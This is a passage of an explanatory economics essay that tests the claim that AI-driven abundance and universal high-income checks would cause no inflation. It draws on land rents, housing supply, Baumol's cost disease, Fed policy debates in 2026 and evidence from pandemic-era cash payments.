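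At the current rate of money growth, output would have to grow by about 6 percent a year for the forecast to come true. US output hasn't grown that fast in any calendar year since 1984, except in 2021, when it rebounded from the pandemic. AI could conceivably raise growth to that rate, and people who predicted slow AI progress in the last few years have mostly been wrong. But two years is very little time to build robot factories and the power stations to run them, and the productivity figures show no sign yet of growth on that scale. Abundance therefore looks unlikely to push output growth above money growth by late 2028.

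However, the forecast could easily come true without abundance, because money growth might fall instead. M2 shrank in 2023 while output grew by about 3 percent, so Musk's condition held, but prices still rose by about 3 percent because people spent money faster. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) shows that total spending on output rose by 6.2 percent over the four quarters of that year, which means that velocity rose by more than 6 percent as people ran down the money they had built up during the pandemic. The condition also held from 1992 to 1994, when M2 barely grew, output grew by more than 3 percent a year, and consumer prices rose by nearly 3 percent a year.

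It may soon happen again. Mutikani reported that investors and economists expected the Fed to raise interest rates to between 4 and 4.25 percent on 9 December, perhaps with another increase in January. If higher rates slowed lending enough, money growth could drop below 3 percent by 2028, and Musk's forecast would come true because of the Fed. A fairer test of AI abundance would be output growth above 6 percent for several years, regardless of M2 growth.

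The forecast is also for an economy without the checks. If the government paid every adult $1,000 a month with new money while banks kept lending as they do now, M2 would grow by about 20 percent in the first year. Output growth of 6 or 7 percent would be enough for Musk's prediction about 2028 to come true, but it would cover only about a third of that increase.

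## Would homes, land and other scarce things still get dearer?

Some probably would, but that can happen without inflation, because the price of one thing can rise relative to others while the general price level stays flat. In the year to August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), consumer prices rose by 3.4 percent on average, energy prices by 16.3 percent and food prices by 2.7 percent. So relative to the average, energy became about 12 percent more expensive and food became slightly cheaper, even though food prices rose.

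Pratyush Rai objected that people with high-income checks would all compete for the same houses, land and schools, which is a point about relative prices. Peter Earle made a similar argument about production in The American Spectator. He predicted that AI might make digital services, standardized manufacturing and logistics much cheaper, but would not make land in Tokyo or Manhattan more abundant or create more human attention. He therefore expects some prices to fall and others to hold steady or rise. He thinks Musk is wrong to treat inflation as a ratio of output to money, because “Prices are not set in the aggregate”.

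Total spending limits the average price, even though Earle is right that nobody sets it. Suppose the islanders who spend $200 a year pay $50 of it to rent plots by the beach and $150 for 50 loaves of bread. If they bid the beach rents up to $100, they have only $100 left for bread, and the price of a loaf falls from $3 to $2. The average price stays the same, and would rise only if the islanders also got more money or spent it faster.

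### The average and the household

A flat price index can hide big gains and losses. Suppose that 60 percent of the average household's basket falls in price by 10 percent and the other 40 percent rises by 15 percent. The price cuts take 6 percent off the cost of the basket and the increases add 6 percent, so the index is flat. But a renter who spends 70 percent of her budget on the things that rose in price pays 7.5 percent more for the same purchases. A retired homeowner who spends only 20 percent on them pays 5 percent less.

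The things Rai had in mind are a large part of the US index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) gives these weights for September:

| Category | Share of the index |
|---|---|
| Shelter | 35.2% |
| Medical care | 8.2% |
| Tuition, school fees and childcare | 2.6% |
| Everything else | 54.0% |

If the first three categories all rose by 15 percent, everything else would have to get about 13 percent cheaper to keep the index flat. That seems achievable in an AI boom. If shelter costs doubled, everything else would have to get 54 percent cheaper, which would be much harder. And if shelter rose to more than 2.8 times its present cost, today's basket would cost more even if everything else in it were free.

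The index also leaves out the price of buying a home, which was part of what worried Rai. It measures only the cost of living in one, using rents and estimates of what owners would pay to rent their own homes. If a plot of land earns $10,000 a year in rent and buyers want a 5 percent return, they will pay $200,000 for it. If they will accept 2 percent, they will pay $500,000. Musk expects interest rates to fall toward zero, so he should expect land prices to rise sharply even if rents stay flat. He could then be right about consumer prices while first-time buyers found homes harder to afford.

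### Land

Land is the clearest case because more money can't produce more of it. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a theoretical study of what happens as machines take over work, lists land, space, minerals and solar radiation as factors in fixed supply. Once machines can do all the work, a shortage of these factors can limit output even though a shortage of labor no longer does.

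It doesn't follow that cheap goods must make land expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modeled an economy with a machine-made good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into the machine-made good. In simplified form, the main result is:

rent on the fixed good = k × (total resources − resources spent on the machine-made good)

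Here k is a constant that reflects how much people want the fixed good. Suppose total resources are 100, people spend 60 of them on the machine-made good, and k is one half. The rent is then 20. If the machine-made good gets 90 percent cheaper and people buy five times as much, they spend only 30 on it and the rent rises to 35. If they buy ten times as much, they still spend 60 and the rent doesn't change. If they buy fifteen times as much, they spend 90 and the rent falls to 5. So land becomes more expensive only if people don't find enough new uses for the cheaper good to keep their spending on it from falling.

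The model has no money, so its rents are relative prices and it can't predict inflation. The result still shows that Rai and Earle need to assume people will eventually have nearly enough of what machines make and start spending the savings on things machines can't make.

This happened with food. The economist Alex Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2 percent do today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent more of their income on other things. By contrast, Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he expects new machine-made goods to keep absorbing most spending, though it could go either way. He imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia, who might have expected people to get their fill of yogurt, yurts and horses and spend the rest of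 their money on singers. Instead, people invented far more things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

So far, the record for housing favors Rai. Americans have had plenty of new things to buy since 1970, but homes have become more expensive relative to incomes. Gyourko's *Thinking About the Growing Housing Affordability Problem* (2026) found that in a typical Los Angeles neighborhood, the median home cost 2.21 times the median household income in 1970 and well over four times by 2000. Nationally, Harvard's *Priced out of the American dream* (2026) puts home prices last year at nearly five times the median income.

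### Positional goods

Some things are valuable partly because other people don't have them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in the 1970s. Examples include a place at the most selective college and the best table in a restaurant. Their supply can't grow as the supply of cars can, because the number of places in the top tenth is fixed.

Michael Saylor, the founder of the Bitcoin-holding company Strategy, used this argument against Musk in August. Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear*, quotes him saying that if everybody gets a house, “someone's going to want a house twice as big”. Saylor thought AI could make necessities almost free, but people would move their spending to whatever still showed status.

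Imas has some experimental support for this. He and a coauthor found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In a later experiment in which people bid for art prints, making a print the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent but AI-made art by only 21 percent. If that holds more widely, machines will be worst at supplying the things people want for their exclusivity. But these experiments involved small purchases, so they are weak evidence of how people would spend a whole income.

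Equal checks wouldn't change who wins most of these contests. If ten families bid for one house and each gets another $75,000 a year, the family that would have won before probably still wins and pays more. Gizmodo quotes an earlier tweet in which Musk said everyone would have “the best medical care, food, home, transport and everything else”. Everyone could have medical care better than today's best, but they can't all have the best home.

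But the effect on inflation is small, because college tuition makes up only 1.3 percent of the consumer price index and most colleges aren't exclusive. Location is the one positional good that takes up a large part of ordinary budgets.

### Baumol's cost disease

Services can also get more expensive even when nothing is in fixed supply. Suppose a barber and a shirt maker both earn $20 an hour. The barber gives two haircuts an hour, so a haircut costs $10, and the shirt maker produces ten shirts, so a shirt costs $2. Then a new machine lets the shirt maker produce twenty shirts an hour, and factory wages double. The barbershop has to pay $40 an hour too or lose its barber to the factory. The barber still gives only two haircuts an hour, so a haircut now costs $20, while a shirt still costs $2. The price of a haircut has risen from five shirts to ten.

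Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, and often use it to explain why medical care and education have become more expensive. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the historical shift in spending between sectors, and changes in relative prices, such as those Baumol described, for only about a quarter. By that estimate, people spend more on doctors and restaurants mainly because they are richer.

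The cost disease might also go away under Musk's forecast. Haircuts became more expensive because barbershops had to compete with factories for workers. If machines did the factory work, laid-off shirt makers would look for jobs in barbershops, and wages there might fall. Musk's checks would work against that, because someone with $75,000 a year doesn't need to cut hair for $20 an hour. The checks could therefore keep human services expensive even when workers had few other job options.

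AI can also do part of the work in these services. On Patel's podcast, Imas described a doctor's job as a set of tasks, many of them paperwork, and suggested that patients might pay extra only to have a human deliver the diagnosis and offer support. If so, most parts of a doctor's visit could get cheaper while the human part got more expensive. Baumol's argument is a weaker objection to Musk than the scarcity of land, because better machines can keep reducing the share of the work that needs people.

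### Would landowners get the money?

Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist, argued that landowners capture much of the benefit of progress. When a city gets richer, people will pay more to live there, and landowners can charge more without doing anything. Dramé applied George's ideas to Musk's proposal and asked how land prices could be kept from rising if people received the checks.

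Landowners would probably collect a noticeable part of the checks, but far from all of the money. Suppose people spend a third of each check on housing, and half of that pays for land. Since the amount of land can't increase, that sixth of the money would go to higher land rents. Checks of $1,000 a month to every adult would cost $3.2 trillion a year, of which landowners would collect about $530 billion. About two thirds of American households own their homes, so many people would in effect pay the higher rent to themselves, while renters would lose that money to landlords.

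The prices of scarce things also depend on how the government funds the checks. If taxes cover them, recipients have more to spend on land and taxpayers have less. In Song's model, such a transfer raises the rent on the fixed good only if the recipient would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the taxpayer would. Taxing people who bid for beach houses might even lower some rents.

George's remedy was to tax the rise in land values and pay it out to everyone as a dividend. This suits the problem unusually well because a tax on land can't reduce the amount of land. Rents would stay high, but the public would get them back, and the dividend would grow as rents rose. Gyourko also recommends taxing land more heavily than buildings, but his reason is that it would make large lots more expensive to keep and so encourage people to build more homes on the same land.

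### Do builders respond to demand?

The checks needn't make housing much more expensive if builders put up enough new homes, as they have before. In 1944 the GI Bill created government-backed mortgages that let millions of veterans buy homes with little or no money down, which increased demand far more than current proposals would. Gyourko points out that prices did not spike, because the country began the biggest homebuilding boom in its history. Levitt and Sons moved specialized crews along rows of nearly identical houses on Long Island and finished 35 houses a day in 1948. This looks more like what Musk expects robots to do than any other historical case.

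Builders respond much less to rising home prices today. Gyourko compared each year's rise in prices with the number of single-family building permits a year later. In Miami, the two rose together in the 1980s and 1990s, when a strong year brought 20,000 to 25,000 permits. The area has not reached 10,000 since 2006, even though its home prices, adjusted for inflation and quality, have risen by 189 percent since 2000. Dallas still issues around 50,000 permits a year and has remained more affordable than most fast-growing cities. Gyourko blames local governments, which consider current residents when deciding on permits but not the people who would have moved in. He warns that when supply barely responds, helping people pay for homes mostly raises prices.

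Researchers at the San Francisco Fed dispute that differences in building rules explain the differences between cities' housing markets. *Housing Affordability and Housing Demand* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) compared 321 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2020. Home prices rose one-for-one with average income, but income growth added almost no homes. Population growth did add homes, and in about 85 percent of areas the number of homes grew faster than the population. The researchers think people in rich countries mostly use extra income to renovate or move somewhere nicer, not to occupy more homes.

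They disagree about permits, but on either account the checks would make homes more expensive. Louie and colleagues' finding is arguably worse for Musk, because it suggests that higher incomes raise home prices even where building is easy. However, their data come from an economy in which people had to live near their jobs. Gyourko notes that Detroit is still affordable but can't replace Phoenix or Miami for most people because it has too few good jobs. Someone living on a check from the Treasury could move to Detroit without finding a job there. If work became optional, demand for homes in San Francisco might fall, while homes near beaches, mountains and people's families might become more expensive.

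In Musk's July example, output rises elevenfold and the money supply fivefold, so at constant velocity the price level falls by 55 percent. Incomes rise fivefold in money terms, and if the one-for-one relationship between rents and incomes holds during such a boom, rents do too. If nobody built any more or better homes, and the whole economy had the same mix of spending as the consumer price index, the output of everything except housing would have to rise about fortyfold, at prices 88 percent lower, for total output to rise elevenfold.

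Yet the basket a household buys today would cost 84 percent more, because shelter alone would cost more than the whole basket does now. An index that updates its weights as people buy more of the cheap things would show the 55 percent fall, and the consumer price index would behave roughly the same way. Someone whose income had risen fivefold could easily afford the higher rent, but a check indexed to the official price level would shrink by more than half while the rent rose fivefold.

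### Can everyone have a penthouse?

Musk addressed this on 18 April, Barchart reported. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*, an X user asked him, “If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?” Musk replied that “everyone can have a penthouse if they want” and recommended Iain Banks' Culture novels, science fiction about a society in which machines provide almost everything.

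That is a reasonable answer if a penthouse means a large apartment with expensive finishes. Robots that could pour concrete, install wiring and lay tile around the clock would make such apartments much cheaper. They would also help with the renovations people seem to want as they get richer, and they could make it cheaper to replace old buildings. Gyourko cites studies of Chicago and New York that found allowing denser building adds no more than 10 to 15 percent to floor space over several decades, partly because redevelopment costs so much. Briefs' *Musk's "Universal High Income" Pitch Hits A 4 Million-Home Wall* (2026) cites Realtor.com economists who put the country's housing shortage at 4 to 10 million homes.

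But cheaper construction doesn't lower prices where the government won't allow more of it. Suppose a house in a town that issues no new permits sells for $1 million, with $400,000 for the building and $600,000 for the land. If robots cut the building cost in half, the town still has the same number of houses and of people who want them. The house still sells for $1 million, and the land is now worth $800,000. The town might allow more construction if its residents became richer and had less need to protect their home values.

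AI can't make a given location bigger. A penthouse overlooking Central Park is expensive because few apartments have the view, and a taller tower in front would block it. Self-driving cars might make distant land more useful by letting people sleep or watch films on the way into town. That would help most of the people who want to be near a city, but not those who want to live on a particular street. Musk's promise of more suites didn't answer the X user's question about who would get the existing one.

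Rai's objection is therefore a good one against "high income", but it doesn't by itself refute "there will not be inflation". Everyone could have enough money for food, robots, furniture and a spacious home in a place that allows building, and many would still be unable to afford the neighborhood they wanted, even if the general price level fell. To refute the inflation claim, Rai would have to show that scarce things are too large a part of the economy for growth in everything else to outweigh them. Shelter makes up 35 percent of the consumer price index, which is enough to make Musk's condition much harder to meet, especially if cities don't allow robots to build more homes.

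## Could spending rise before the extra goods arrive?

Spending could rise first because the Treasury could send out checks within weeks, while a robot factory or a power station takes years to build. Until new ones open, people would spend the checks on about the same supply of goods as before.

The island again starts with $100 in circulation, a velocity of 2 and 50 loaves a year at $4 each. The islanders order ovens that will double the number of loaves but won't be ready until the second year. At the start of the first year, the government prints $50 and shares it out.

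| | Money | Total spending | Loaves | Price of a loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $200 | 50 | $4 |
| Year 1, checks arrive | $150 | $300 | 50 | $6 |
| Year 2, ovens arrive | $150 | $300 | 100 | $3 |

Over the two years, output doubles while money grows by only 50 percent, so Musk's condition holds. The price of bread first rises by 50 percent, then falls until it is 25 percent lower than at the start.

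Building the ovens can raise the price of bread in the first year. Suppose a fifth of the bakers spend that year building them, and the future owners pay them with cash that would otherwise have gone unspent. If people still spend $300 on bread and there are only 40 loaves, each loaf costs $7.50.

Some islanders would wait for the cheaper bread. If everyone held on to the extra $50 until the second year, the price would stay at $4 in the first. People can put off replacing a car when they expect cheaper ones, but not paying the rent. Waiting would be especially hard for the people Musk most wants to help, because they would have just lost their wages.

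The later fall in prices might also never come. A central bank that wanted 2 percent inflation, as the Fed does, would let spending grow in the second year until a loaf of bread cost about $6.12, rather than let the price halve. The first year's jump would become permanent, because the Fed doesn't try to reverse past price increases.

### What people expect

Even without checks, spending could rise before output does, because people who believe that AI will make them richer may start spending more in advance.

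The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published an early model of this in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). Four BIS economists treated AI as a permanent productivity gain that varies by industry. They assumed that AI speeds up productivity growth for ten years and that the central bank uses a simple rule to adjust interest rates when inflation changes. They then compared two kinds of household.

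In the first case, nobody expects the gains. Companies can produce more, but people haven't yet raised their spending to match, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts rates. Over time, higher incomes and new investment raise demand, inflation picks up moderately, and the central bank has to raise rates above where they started. In the second case, households and companies expect the gains and spend more before they arrive, so inflation rises immediately. At a Bank of Spain conference later that year, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) said that expectations affect the path inflation takes but not where it ends up.

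Musk's predictions could encourage people to spend before the extra goods arrive. He has told tens of millions of people that abundance is coming and that money won't matter in 2036. Most of them can't spend that expected income today, because no bank will lend against a share of a future robot economy. The checks would remove that obstacle by giving people part of the income in advance.

The main reason to doubt that the first BIS model describes Musk's future, though, is that it has no mass unemployment. In *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* (2024), BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues noted that demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. If demand trails supply, AI lowers inflation. In *AI and the global economy* (July 2026), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues wrote that AI could raise inflation before lowering it, and that standard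 models tend to make AI inflationary because households spend before their incomes rise. But they expected the inflationary effect to be smaller, or even reversed, if the boom outran expectations or if people saved more for fear of losing their jobs.

Musk predicts both, so if he is right, inflation might well fall from the start without the checks. But a guaranteed high income is meant to remove the fear that would otherwise make people save.

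### Goods or services?

The timing of the gains matters as much as people's expectations, according to Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro (2026), in *Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?* They modeled a 10 percent rise in productivity in a small economy that trades with the rest of the world. A temporary rise in services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, lowers inflation for a while. Permanent gains have different effects depending on where and how fast they come:

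| A permanent 10% gain | In services | In traded goods |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Inflation falls or barely changes | Inflation rises |
| Gradually | Inflation rises | Inflation falls |

When the gain is gradual and in services, people expect higher incomes and spend early, as in the BIS model. The pattern reverses in the traded-goods column because world markets largely set the prices of those goods. A sudden gain in traded goods mostly raises wages, and people spend the extra on services, which can't expand as quickly. With a gradual gain, investors bid up the country's currency in advance, and imports get cheaper right away.

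The last cell is probably the best support Musk has in this research, because he expects robots to make physical goods and they will presumably spread gradually. But the result depends on the currency rising, and robots can't raise the dollar against the euro and the yuan if Europe and China get them at the same time. The United States is also far too large for its own demand to leave world prices unchanged.

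None of these models includes government checks. Ambrosino and colleagues show that spending can rise before output does even when people have only their own incomes and savings to spend.

### The neutral interest rate

A central bank can restrain early spending by raising interest rates, but it has to know how high to set them. The neutral interest rate is the rate, after inflation, at which total spending matches what the economy can produce. If the Fed sets rates below it, people and companies try to buy more than the economy can produce.

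Expected growth tends to raise the neutral rate. Someone who expects to earn twice as much in ten years has good reason to borrow now and repay later. One person can do that, but a whole country can't consume next decade's output today, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to wait. In the simplest textbook version:

neutral rate = impatience + (expected growth ÷ willingness to wait)

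Impatience is the interest rate people would need to put off spending even if their incomes never grew. Willingness to wait measures how strongly they respond to interest rates. If impatience is 1 percent and willingness to wait is 1, raising expected growth from 2 percent to 6 percent raises the neutral rate from 3 percent to 7 percent. Faster expected growth does usually come with higher real interest rates, but the link has been much looser than in this example, partly because rich people save a large share of any gains.

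Companies add to the pressure when they borrow to invest. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on 13 November that permanently faster productivity growth might increase "firms' desire to invest and, hence, their demand for funding", raising interest rates. He thought this could happen even if inflation declined (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). The checks would probably push the neutral rate up further, since they would go largely to people who spend most of their income and would give everyone less reason to save.

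Suppose the neutral rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent and the Fed doesn't notice. It keeps its rate at 4 percent with inflation at 3 percent, so borrowers pay 1 percent after inflation, 2 points below the neutral rate. Spending outgrows output and inflation rises to 4 percent. Borrowers now pay nothing after inflation, the gap has widened to 3 points, and spending grows faster still. To stop this, the Fed has to raise its rate by more than inflation has risen.

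Musk expects interest rates to drift toward zero. That could happen even during explosive growth if prices were already falling quickly. A real rate of 6 percent with prices falling 6 percent a year gives a quoted rate of about zero. But during the building phase, when prices are still rising, a quoted rate near zero would be much too low.

### The argument at the Fed

A milder version of Musk's argument has divided the Federal Reserve for most of 2026. Late in 2025, before he became Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh wrote in The Wall Street Journal that AI would be a “significant disinflationary force”. According to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), he reasoned that an economy that gets more from the same resources can grow faster without inflation, which leaves the Fed room to cut rates. Warsh's case for cheaper borrowing relied on future output,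 as does Musk's case for handing out money.

Most economists in a survey by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Clark Center didn't expect AI to do much to lower inflation (GlobeSt, 2026). Of the 45 academics surveyed, 58 percent thought the AI boom would change inflation by 0.2 percentage points or less, 28 percent expected it to raise inflation by more than that, and 13 percent expected it to lower inflation by more than that. In May, MarketWatch's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026) called Warsh's solution to inflation a trap and noted that much of his case for lower rates relied on a boom he was only predicting.

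Other Fed officials objected mainly to the timing. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said it would be risky to count on future productivity “to solve our inflation problem today”. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said she was bullish, but that companies were telling her they hadn't seen the productivity yet. Axios pointed out that productivity had started to rise before most companies adopted AI. On 19 November, Jefferson said the AI buildout was currently raising demand and inflation. He expected any relief from productivity only “in the future” and gave no date, according to *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026).

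Warsh took over the Fed in May and has not yet acted on his argument. In *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), his August speech at the Fed's Jackson Hole conference, he asked whether AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity, “And if so, when?” He had set up a task force on the question, but said its findings would not affect current decisions. The Fed's “predominant focus right now should be on prices”, he said. The Fed raised rates by a quarter point in September and held them in October. By then Warsh was warning that the path to AI wealth could be “very bumpy”, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

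He still makes the long-run claim, saying at a San Francisco conference on 16 November that AI could “supercharge idea generation” and keep growth well above its long-run average. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called the theory a long-run bet, made while AI was clearly adding to inflation. The long-run claim is compatible with AI adding to inflation now, and the BIS bulletin includes both views. They pose a problem only if today's policy is based on the long run, as Musk's checks would be if they started soon.

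There is a real risk on the other side. Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* argued that if the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, high rates will mean less equipment, fewer new facilities and slower homebuilding. The last of these is the most worrying. A company that expects enormous profits from a data center will build it whether it borrows at 5 percent or 6, but a homebuilder may not go ahead at 6. The Fed could end up restraining AI demand by holding back the supply of homes, which are already scarce. (Warsh mentioned strains in housing at Jackson Hole.)

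The late 1990s offer some support for both sides. In 1999, Fed chair Alan Greenspan argued that productivity gains were holding down inflation, which had been low. But as Ambrosino and colleagues recount, he warned in the same speech that rising share prices were increasing demand faster than productivity could increase supply. Inflation then rose, and the Fed raised rates, until the recession of 2001.

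### The building boom so far

AI investment is already adding to demand. Warsh said in August that business investment in equipment and intangibles had grown by around 9 percent over the previous year, the fastest since 2021, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. In a July bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues put US spending on data centers, their equipment and factories for IT hardware at 0.8 percent of GDP. Companies have announced data center plans worth about $1.5 trillion, so most of the building is still to come. Industry forecasts show worldwide AI investment rising from $500 billion a year now to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030.

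More and more of the money is borrowed. AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to the bulletin. When a company borrows savings that would otherwise have sat idle and uses them to pay electricians, total spending rises even if the money supply doesn't. Rising share prices also increase spending, because shareholders who feel richer tend to spend more. AI companies made up 40 percent of the value of the US stock market in 2025, up from 24 percent three years earlier.

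Supply has been slower to respond. AI companies have increased their investment far more than chipmakers have, so they have been bidding against each other and everyone else for a limited number of chips. Phones and laptops need memory chips too. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Inflation runs hotter than expected* that computer prices, after falling for years, rose by nearly 10 percent in the year to September, and that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. Fed governor Lisa Cook also saw AI pushing up the cost of software, construction labor, electricity and water.

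Some of this should reverse. High chip prices are a good reason to build chip factories, and prices may fall a long way when those open. But until then, the boom is making robots and power stations more expensive to build, since they need many of the same chips, copper and electricians.

These amounts are small next to Musk's proposal. Spending of 0.8 percent of GDP is about $260 billion a year. Checks of $1,000 a month for every adult would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about twelve times as much. People would save some of that, and taxes could offset much of the rest. But if new money paid for the checks, the Fed would face a far larger rise in demand than the one that already worries its officials.

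### How much of current inflation is due to AI?

The effect on inflation is probably a few tenths of a percentage point, out of about 4. Consumer prices rose by 0.4 percent between September and October. Because of the government shutdown, there is no October 2025 figure for a year-over-year comparison, but Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, estimated that prices were up 4 percent over the year, compared with 3.7 percent in September. He estimated core inflation at 2.8 percent.

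Gasoline accounts for more of this than AI does. Its price rose by more than 37 percent in a year, mostly because of the Iran war. Gasoline made up roughly 3 percent of the index before the increase, so it added about 1.1 percentage points. The war also raised costs indirectly, and Rugaber noted higher prices in October for air fares, public transportation and delivery services.

AI's direct contribution is much smaller because people spend so little on the things it has made more expensive. Computers and phones together make up less than 1 percent of the index, so a 10 percent rise in both would add less than 0.1 points. Goldman Sachs put the effect of electricity costs at 0.1 to 0.2 points, only part of which is due to data centers. These figures exclude any effect of AI spending on wages and on prices in general, which nobody can measure well. According to the BIS bulletin, the inflationary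 effects might already be emerging, “albeit modestly”.

The effect of tariffs is harder to separate. National Tree Company, which imports artificial Christmas trees, told Rugaber that tariffs had forced it to raise prices by 10 to 15 percent last year. Tariffs have come down since, and its current problem is diesel. If other importers are in the same position, tariffs explain this autumn's rise in inflation less well than they explain why many goods cost more than in 2024.

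Inflation is widespread, however. Warsh found that 54 percent of the 199 components in the Fed's preferred price index had risen by more than 3 percent in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. Rainey (2026), in *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing*, quoted Bank of America's warning that the Fed “seems to be falling behind the curve”. The Fed's rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent in November, or about zero after inflation. Fed officials have usually put the neutral real rate near 1 percent in recent years, and if AI has raised it, policy is looser than they think.

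A war caused most of the rise in inflation in 2026, so the year is poor evidence that an AI boom causes high inflation. It is better evidence that we shouldn't count on AI to keep prices down in the boom's early years, because inflation rose in the third quarter while output grew quickly.

### A rule for starting the checks

The timing objection is that payments could go out before the extra goods arrive. In principle, a good enough rule could prevent this, most obviously by delaying payments until output has grown. The AI Dividend proposed in Semafor would similarly wait for economic triggers.

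GDP growth would make a bad trigger. GDP includes a data center in the year companies build it, although households can't consume data centers. A trigger set at 3 percent growth would have gone off in the third quarter of 2026, during a building boom, with inflation near 4 percent. Early GDP figures also change. Rugaber reported in early November that GDP grew 3.4 percent that quarter, but the figure has since been revised to 4.3 percent.

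Prices would make a better trigger. Congress could set a path for the consumer price index that rises 2 percent a year, and allow new money for the checks only when the index is below that path. Nobody would have to forecast AI progress, bank lending or velocity, because all of them affect prices. At constant velocity, each percentage point below the path would allow about $870 of new money per adult, so a 3-point gap would allow about $2,600. If the path had started in October 2025, prices would now be about 2 points above it, and no checks would go out.

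This rule answers the objection, but it doesn't provide a high income. Paying each adult $40,000 in new money would require prices to be almost a third below the path, and output would have to grow enough to create the same gap again the next year. The rule also allows no payments before the abundance arrives, so taxes would have to fund checks for people who lose their jobs before then.

Even a perfect trigger for the payments wouldn't stop people from spending in anticipation of them. If Congress passed a law in 2027 promising everyone $40,000 a year from 2032, many people would stop saving for retirement and start spending more in 2027. The Fed would have to be free to raise rates years before the payments began. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that he wished economists understood the economy well enough to set interest rates by a formula. They don't yet understand it well enough to do that,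 or to set the size of the checks by a formula.

Congress would also have to keep to the rule in years when the rule set the new-money payment at zero. Voters would dislike losing the payment, but they also dislike inflation. In an Associated Press survey of 100,000 voters in November's midterm elections, about nine in ten said the cost of living was a major or crucial factor in their vote. Republicans lost their majorities in both the House and the Senate in those elections.

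## What happened to prices when people were handed cash?

The effect on prices depended mainly on whether businesses could produce more. The United States sent out checks in 2020 and 2021 as part of a much larger relief effort, which added about 2.5 percentage points to inflation, according to two studies. In Kenya, a charity gave villages cash worth 16 percent of their yearly output, and prices rose by 0.1 percent. Estimates for Alaska's oil dividend are too imprecise to show whether it raised prices. Iran began its payments just as it cut energy subsidies, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. None of these places combined large, permanent payments with a boom in automated production, so none is a direct test of Musk's claim.

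### The pandemic checks

Congress approved three rounds of checks for most Americans, of up to $1,200 per adult in March 2020, $600 that December and $1,400 in March 2021. The checks came to roughly $800 billion, about a sixth of the relief in the three laws that authorized them. In *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) put the laws at $2.2 trillion, $900 billion and $1.9 trillion. Together, the laws were about four and a half times as large, as a share of GDP, as the stimulus that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But sending every adult $1,000 a month for one year would cost about four times as much as all three rounds of checks.

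The funding was close to what Musk seems to have in mind. The Treasury borrowed the money, and the Fed and commercial banks ended up holding much of the debt. M2 grew by 26 percent in the year to February 2021, while real output grew by about 2 percent. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. The IEA essay treats this as the predictable result of creating too much money, and Musk could fairly say the same.

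But his rule overpredicts how much prices rose. M2 rose by about 40 percent from February 2020 to its peak in spring 2022, and output rose by about 4 percent. If velocity had stayed constant, prices would have risen by 35 percent. Consumer prices had risen by about 14 percent by June 2022, because people were still holding a lot of the money.

Timing made a difference too. Consumer prices rose by only 1.4 percent during 2020, when unemployment was high and many businesses were closed. Most of the inflation came after the third round of checks, which reached people when the economy had largely recovered. The comparison is imperfect because people who couldn't go out in 2020 saved some of their first checks and spent the money in 2021.

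### How much inflation did the relief cause?

Some of the best-known estimates come from comparing countries that spent different amounts. In *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*, de Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022) at the Federal Reserve measured each country's excess inflation by subtracting its 2015 to 2019 average from its inflation in the year to the end of 2021. They then related this excess to stimulus in that country and in its trading partners. They estimate that US stimulus added about 2.5 percentage points to US inflation, roughly half of the excess. The stimulus led people to buy more goods but had no noticeable effect on industrial production. They warn that 2.5 points may be too high, because the countries that spent most may also have been hit hardest and so rebounded most strongly.

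Fernanda Nechio and Òscar Jordà of the San Francisco Fed found that countries with more aggressive relief had disproportionately large increases in inflation in late 2021. *Fiscal policy design and inflation* (Hale, Leer and Nechio, 2025) later found smaller effects, using weekly data from ten large economies from February 2020 to September 2021. Relief worth 10 percent of GDP raised inflation by 0.4 percentage points after three months, or by 0.6 points if consumers were becoming more confident. If the relief included cash payments and confidence was improving, inflation rose by nearly 0.7 points within two weeks.

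These estimates are lower partly because the data stop in September 2021, before most of the inflation occurred. They are still useful for designing relief, because they suggest that cash raises prices sooner and by more than other kinds of support.

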